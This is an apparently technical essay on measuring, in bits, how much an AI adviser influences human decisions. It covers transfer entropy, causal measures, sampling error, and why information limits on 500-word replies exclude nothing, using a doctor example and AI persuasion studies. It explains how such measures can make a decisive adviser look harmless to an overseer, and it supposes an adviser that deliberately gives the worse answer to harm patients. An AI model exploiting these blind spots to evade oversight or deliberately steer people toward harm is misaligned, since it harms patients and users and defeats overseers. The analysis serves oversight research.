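P(A | do(M=m)) = Σ_z p(z) P(A | m, z).

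The log in step 4 could come from an app whose recommendations match her mood 90% of the time and have a small effect on whether she runs. Suppose that on energetic days she runs 80% of the time if the app recommends it and 70% if it doesn't, while on tired days the figures are 30% and 20%. Overall, she then runs on 75% of the days when the app recommends running and 25% of the others, as in the log. The formula gives 55% and 45% instead. If the app chose its recommendations by coin toss, they would carry 0.007 bits about her decision instead of 0.19.

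This adjustment fails if the app's recommendation matches her mood every time. The log then contains no tired day on which the app recommended a run, so it can't show whether she would have run on such a day. The log would be the same whether she always obeyed the app or ignored it and followed her mood.

### Zero scores with total influence

Suppose instead that the app recommends at random. On half of all days the user is in a contrary mood and does the opposite of what it recommends, and on the other days she obeys. Every recommendation determines what she does, but she runs equally often after either one, so transfer entropy and directed information are both zero. Only someone who knows her mood can see the connection, and that person would measure 1 bit.

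*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) argues that transfer entropy does not measure the flow of information. It uses two examples based on exclusive-or, a rule whose result depends on whether two inputs differ. In one, two series of coin tosses jointly determine a third series, whose next value is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. The transfer entropy from each series of tosses to the third series is zero. If the analyst also conditions on the other series of tosses, each transfer entropy is 1 bit. The two then total 2 bits, although the third series has only 1 bit of uncertainty to explain.

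In their other example, a series X of coin tosses acts on a series Y, whose next value is 1 if the present values of X and Y differ. The app would work like this if it recommended "do the same as yesterday" or "do the opposite". The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, but James and colleagues argue that this bit shouldn't be attributed to X alone. Neither series' past alone helps predict Y's next value, but together they determine it. Conditioning on X's past instead of Y's would attribute the same bit to Y's past. Conditioning removes information that two sources share but adds information available only from the combination. Directed information is essentially a sum of transfer entropies, so James and colleagues conclude it has the same flaws.

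The app that recommends "the same" or "the opposite" determines what the user does, so 1 bit is a sensible score for its influence, even if nobody can say how much of the bit came from the app. The score of zero in the other example is more dangerous for an overseer, because it makes a decisive adviser look harmless. Both examples show that the scores of several advisers don't always add up to their joint influence.

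Conditioning on the past can also hide lasting influence. Suppose a user picks one of eight training plans on the app's advice on the first day and follows it out of habit for a year. The choice of plan contributes at most 3 bits to that year's directed information. After the first few days it adds nothing more, because her own past predicts everything she does.

### Causal measures

Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a measure called information flow, which replaces observed probabilities with the results of interventions. Each message m has a distribution of decisions that would follow if somebody forced the adviser to send m. Information flow is the average KL divergence of these distributions from their mean, with both averages weighted by how often the adviser sends each message.

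Dominik Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of the causal arrow from message to decision by comparing the actual situation with one in which the arrow is cut. In that case, the user receives a message drawn at random, with the usual frequencies but independently of the real one. The arrow's strength is the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution of moods, messages and decisions from the joint distribution that cutting the arrow would produce.

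The table compares the measures, in bits per decision. Each mood is equally likely, and so is each message.

| Adviser and user | Log without mood | Log with mood | Ay and Polani | Janzing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App matches mood, user ignores it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| App matches mood, user obeys it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| App recommends at random, user is contrary half the time | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

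James and colleagues conjecture that Ay and Polani's measure also mishandles joint influences. In the last row, that measure gives zero because forcing the message doesn't change how often she runs. It would give 1 bit if the intervention also fixed her mood. Janzing and colleagues' measure gives the right answer in every row, but calculating it requires knowing the causal diagram and its probabilities, including how she would react in each mood to messages the app never sends when she is in that mood.

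The most reliable way to learn how people react is to choose the message at random. If the app picks its recommendation by coin toss each morning, the recommendation can't depend on her mood, and the ordinary mutual information between recommendation and decision equals Ay and Polani's information flow. Randomizing on one morning in ten would also work, if the analyst uses only those mornings.

Small effects take many trials to detect. An experiment needs nearly 800 mornings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 45% and a 55% chance of running, at the usual 5% significance level. Sending messages at random also doesn't reveal the contrary user unless somebody records her mood. And an experiment measures only the effects of the messages it sends, while some messages are too dangerous to try. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which studies people who had delusional episodes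 while using chatbots, describes experimentally manipulating the chatbot as the gold standard, but unethical.

### Spurious bits from small samples

Two unrelated records almost never look completely unrelated. If an analyst sorts messages into r types and decisions into c types, n exchanges produce on average about

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2n ln 2)

bits of spurious mutual information. This follows from a result that Tsur and colleagues describe. When there is no real dependence, 2n times the estimate in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average is its number of degrees of freedom, here (r − 1)(c − 1).

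With 100 types of message, 10 types of decision and 1,000 exchanges, there are 99 × 9 = 891 degrees of freedom, and the formula gives 0.64 bits, about a fifth of the 3.3 bits needed to predict the decision perfectly. The formula somewhat underestimates the error here, because the log contains an average of only one exchange per combination of message type and decision type. If all types are equally common, a direct calculation gives about 0.75 bits. Reducing the error to 0.01 bits would take about 64,000 exchanges, whereas 1,000 are enough with 10 types of message and a yes/no decision.

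Adding history makes the error much larger. If the analyst also conditions on the previous decision, there are 10,000 possible combinations for the same 1,000 exchanges, and most of the combinations that occur appear only once. The estimate for an adviser with no influence is then about 2.5 bits out of a possible 3.3. An analyst who shortens the history to avoid this may attribute to the adviser decisions that the user's habits explain.

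Shuffled logs contain the same kind of error, so the analyst can subtract their average score from the real log's score. This works well when there is little real dependence, but less well when the shuffled average is close to the maximum, because the real score can then be only slightly higher, even if the dependence is strong.

### Free text

Counting works worst on free text. If all 1,000 messages are different and each is treated as its own type, exactly one decision follows each type, so the messages seem to predict the decisions perfectly. The estimate is then the full 3.3 bits, even if nobody read the messages. Shuffling the logs also gives 3.3 bits, so the shuffle test can't detect any influence.

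The analyst can reduce the number of message types by grouping similar messages using text embeddings, the lists of numbers that Song and colleagues used to represent meaning. By the data-processing inequality, the groups can't carry more information about the decision than the full text. They may carry much less if "take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" end up in the same group.

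Variational bounds avoid counting altogether. The analyst trains a model to predict decisions from messages and tests it on exchanges it hasn't seen. If a decision has 1 bit of entropy and the model's predictions leave an average of 0.9 bits, the messages carry at least 0.1 bits. A better model might find more. MINE, one of several neural estimators that *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) describes, uses a different bound:

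I(M;A) ≥ E_real[f] − ln E_shuffled[eᶠ] (in nats).

Here f is a neural network trained to score real message-decision pairs higher than shuffled ones. Two related methods, DINE and TREET, estimate directed information and transfer entropy, respectively.

These bounds hold for averages over all possible data, so an estimate from a small sample can be too high, especially if the network has memorised the exchanges it is scoring. Transfer entropy is the difference between two uncertainties, one with the messages and one without, so an estimate of it can also be too high if the model given only the user's history predicts poorly. Some of what her history could have explained is then counted as the adviser's influence.

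The estimate also depends on which model computes it. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) used language models to estimate how much information summaries carried about the original text. Changing the estimating model shifted all the results by a fixed amount but preserved the trends. Such estimates are therefore safer for comparing advisers than for checking whether an adviser stays below a limit in bits.

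### Applications to conversations

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model to estimate transfer entropy directly from text. The model predicts a speaker's next message twice, once with the other speaker's recent messages and once without them. The estimate is how much those messages improve the prediction, measured in bits per token (a word or part of a word).

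They applied this to 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity. Using shuffled conversations for comparison, they chose a window of 16 turns. The persuader's messages improved predictions of the other person's replies by 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 bits in the other direction. The gap was also large when they used two other language models.

But the score had no detectable relationship with whether the person donated (p = 0.84). Some persuasion strategies, such as telling a personal story, were associated with lower scores. In 133 counselling sessions, therapists scored higher in the low-quality sessions (1.62 bits per token) than in the high-quality ones (0.76). A high score may therefore mean only that one speaker is setting the topic.

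Goodall and colleagues also show that the method of hiding text from the model can greatly change the estimate. In a separate analysis of student essays, they estimated how much a premise reveals about the claim it supports. Deleting text from the model's input gave an estimate of 0.84 bits per token, while leaving the text in place but blocking access to it gave 6.68. They argue that the conversation results avoid this error because both predictions use text of the same length.

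All these conversations were between people, and Goodall and colleagues mention conversations with AI only as a possible use. *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) adapts a transfer-entropy method from interactions between people to interactions with robots. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) simulates a user and a machine and finds that the mutual information between them rises as the user depends more on the machine.

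*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) studies influence between AI models by comparing how a model writes to a different model with how it writes to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku strongly affected its partners' use of bold type, references to being an AI, and language for ending the conversation. The models' wording became more alike, but their similarity in meaning stayed flat or fell. The study is closer to an experiment than to an analysis of logs because the researchers chose each model's partner.

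*The Dynamics of Delusion* analyses chat logs from people whose delusions seemed to have been triggered by a chatbot. Its statistical model tracks how delusional statements by either side predict later ones by the other, and lets these influences build up over time. The study describes the result as statistical dependence, which might have a hidden common cause. For example, a worsening illness could lead someone both to write more delusional messages and to ask questions that draw delusional answers from the chatbot.

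## Computing the limits for a yes/no answer, a menu and free text

Logs exist only once an adviser is in use, but an overseer can calculate some of its limits beforehand. Take a hospital doctor who treats infections and could consult any of three advisers. The first answers yes or no when she asks whether to give a patient penicillin. The second picks one of ten antibiotics. The third writes 500 words of advice. The calculation has the same four steps for each:

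1. Count the possible messages, N. The message size is log₂ N bits.
2. Count the actions open to the doctor. Log₂ of that number caps how much of the adviser's choice can reach the patient.
3. Estimate r, the probability of the feared event when the message is picked at random. The adviser can't raise the probability above N × r.
4. If N × r is 1 or more, the limit excludes nothing.

For the yes/no adviser, N is 2 and the message size is 1 bit. The doctor either gives penicillin or withholds it, so the cap from her actions is also 1 bit. Suppose the feared event is a fatal allergic reaction, and deciding by coin toss would kill one patient in a million. The adviser can raise the risk to at most two in a million, even if it knows who is allergic and always gives the worse answer.

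For the menu, N is 10 and the message size is 3.3 bits. If an antibiotic picked at random also carries a risk of one in a million, the adviser can raise that risk to at most ten in a million. The risk reaches that figure if no patient is allergic to more than one of the drugs.

### The information content of 500 words

Possible messages are harder to count for free text. Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) puts the average English word at 4.5 letters, so 500 words and their spaces take about 2,750 characters. If every string of letters and spaces were equally likely, each character would carry log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, and the whole text would carry about 13,100 bits. But nearly all those strings are gibberish, and real English is much easier to predict.

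Shannon used a guessing game to measure how much easier it is to predict the next character when you know the text before it. A player who has seen the text so far guesses the next character until they get it right. In one passage of 102 characters, the player needed only one guess for 79. The list of how many guesses each character took contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin who made the same guesses could use the list to reconstruct it. Most entries in the list are 1, so it takes far fewer bits to write down. For players who could see 100 characters of context, Shannon calculated an entropy of between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

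A language model can take the twin's place. It assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and recording the token that comes next takes about log₂(1/p) bits. Anyone with a copy of the model can recover the text from those bits. *LLMZip* (2023) explains that the average number of bits per character is an upper limit on the entropy of English, because a better predictor might need fewer.

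| Method | Bits per character | Bits in 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing game | 0.6–1.3 | 1,650–3,575 |
| Betting on the next character (Cover and King) | 1.25–1.35 | 3,440–3,710 |
| Language model (LLMZip) | 0.84 | 2,320 |
| Slow, powerful compression program (CMIX) | 1.17 | 3,220 |
| Ordinary compression program (xz) | 1.99 | 5,470 |

The betting figures come from *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009), and those for the two compression programs from *StateSMix* (2026), which gives results on a standard extract from Wikipedia. The LLMZip figure is for a document that was probably not in the model's training data. *Llamazip* (2025), which quotes that figure, reports an average of 2.07 bits per character for its own program, so using a language model doesn't guarantee a low figure. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game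 Simulation*, puts the true value at 1.1 bits or less.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that poetry takes more bits per character than Wikipedia, so no single figure suits all English. Their models' estimates were within Shannon's range at 100 characters of context, and on ordinary web text they were still decreasing slowly at 10,000. For a 500-word message, one bit per character is a reasonable round number, which gives a total of 2,750 bits, or roughly 3,000.

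Many of those bits only distinguish between different ways of saying the same thing. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rewrite AI-generated replies as briefly as possible, then compressed the result. This reduced the replies to about 3% of their original size. At that rate, the content of 500 words would fit into about 660 bits.

### Why the limit is empty for free text

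The figure of 3,000 bits is an average for ordinary English, and nothing forces an adviser to write ordinary English. To turn the average into a cap, an overseer could run every reply through a fixed language model and block any that takes more than L bits to encode. Every reply m that passes then has a probability q(m) of at least 2⁻ᴸ under the model. Since 2ᴸ × q(m) is at least 1 for all of these replies, the proof of the factor-of-N bound still works, and gives

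P* ≤ 2ᴸ × r.

P* is the highest probability the adviser can give the event, and r is now the event's probability when the reply is a random sample from the language model. The baseline is therefore ordinary-looking text instead of random letters, which no doctor would act on.

With L = 3,000, the factor is about 10⁹⁰³. About four words carry 20 bits, which is enough to use up the guarantee for a one-in-a-million event. Shannon's lowest estimate would reduce the factor for 500 words to 10⁴⁹⁷, and a trusted program that rewrote every reply in 660 bits would reduce it to 10¹⁹⁹, but neither reduction makes any practical difference.

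Collecting better evidence about r can't make the limit useful either. If even one permitted text reliably causes the event, a random sample has at least a 1 in 2ᴸ chance of being that text, so the bound is 1 or more. The limit therefore excludes an event only if no permitted text reliably causes it. The designers can check this when there are ten possible answers, but not when there are 2³⁰⁰⁰.

Counting the doctor's possible actions gives a tighter limit. Suppose she can order four drugs, choosing each from a list of 1,000 and giving it at one of 20 doses. That allows at most 1.6 × 10¹⁷ orders, or 57 bits. The factor argument works for actions too, so the adviser can make an event at most 1.6 × 10¹⁷ times as likely as it would be if the order were picked at random. But four random drugs at random doses would often be dangerous, so this limit rules nothing out. It also covers only prescriptions,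 and the adviser could use 500 words to ask her to do something else.

| Adviser | Message size | Cap from the doctor's actions | Largest factor | What the limit excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 | A risk above 2 in a million, if the baseline is 1 in a million |
| Menu of ten | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 10 | A risk above 10 in a million, if the baseline is 1 in a million |
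| 500 words | About 3,000 bits | 57 bits | About 10⁹⁰³ | Nothing, unless the baseline is below 1 in 10⁹⁰³ |

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem adds no further limit in the last column, because the open-loop baseline for a doctor who always obeys already includes all the removable entropy.

### Measured effects in bits

Suppose half of a large group gets a message that raises the chance of choosing "yes" from 50% to 60%, while the other half gets no message. Overall, 55% choose "yes". If h(P) is the entropy of an event with probability P, the mutual information between getting the message and choosing "yes" is

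h(0.55) − ½ [h(0.5) + h(0.6)] = 0.9928 − 0.9855 = 0.0073 bits.

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured effects of about this size in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age, from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that tried to increase their agreement. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

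The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after spending eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

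| Persuader | Increase in agreement over control (points) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 0.002 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 0.003 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 0.004 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 0.005 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 0.007 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 | 0.007 |
| AI | 13.9 | 0.014 |

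The last column is a conversion, not a result from the study. It assumes that half the people have the persuasive conversation and half have the control one, that the control group's average rating is 50, and that anyone forced to answer yes or no would say "yes" with a probability equal to their rating, so somebody at 70 would say "yes" 70% of the time. Under these assumptions, the AI raises the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 63.9%, which corresponds to 0.014 bits. With a control average of 30, the figure would be 0.015 bits.

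Other assumptions give larger figures, though still small ones. The full rating contains more information than a yes/no answer, about 0.04 bits if ratings in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 points. An AI that could argue equally well for either side could move the share of "yes" answers between 36.1% and 63.9%, which gives it a capacity of 0.056 bits.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 4.5 to 10 months later, the changes in attitude had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader was a person or an AI. In the fourth experiment, AI had raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, but its effect on donations was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

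An effect on opinions may be a poor guide to an effect on behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested eight persuasion strategies and found no correlation between a strategy's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing. Overall, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. Signing is a yes/no action, so converting the effect to bits requires no assumption about ratings. If half the people have the conversation, an increase of 19.7 points corresponds to between 0.03 and 0.11 bits, whatever the signing rate without the conversation.

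### Why thousands of bits become hundredths

Most of the gap between 3,000 bits and 0.014 comes from the yes/no format and the design of the experiments, not from people resisting persuasion. A yes/no decision can contain at most 1 bit, however long the message that prompted it. The experiments also compare people who had a persuasive conversation with people who didn't, and knowing which group someone was in provides at most 1 bit. Only the fall from 1 bit to 0.014 reflects the participants, most of whom would have given the same answer without the conversation.

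Message length mattered in the persuasion experiments, but not because short messages held too few bits. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to about 51 words per message and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, it did no better than the coached debaters. They link this to the number of factual claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. They changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate the two. A 51-word message still contains about 280 bits, far more than a yes/no decision can use. The effect in bits halved when the messages were cut by 83%. Shorter messages may therefore make an adviser less persuasive, but the size of the message doesn't tell us by how much.

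A few bits can also help a capable recipient a lot, although it's easy to give them too much credit. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Haiku, a small language model, ask the larger Claude Opus ten yes/no questions about each problem. Opus's full solutions to a set of school maths problems averaged about 3,200 bits, by a generous count. With only those ten bits of help, Haiku solved 23% of the problems that Opus could solve but Haiku had first got wrong. It still solved 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from making it think again. In geometry the figures were 37% and 28%, and in a set of competition problems Haiku did slightly better without Opus.

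Small effects on individuals can add up when many people decide together. Suppose a committee of 101 people votes on a proposal, and each member independently has a 50% chance of voting for it. The proposal passes half the time. If a message to the whole committee raises each member's chance to 60%, the proposal passes 98% of the time. If the message is sent half the time, each vote contains 0.007 bits of information about whether it was sent, while the committee's decision contains 0.26 bits.
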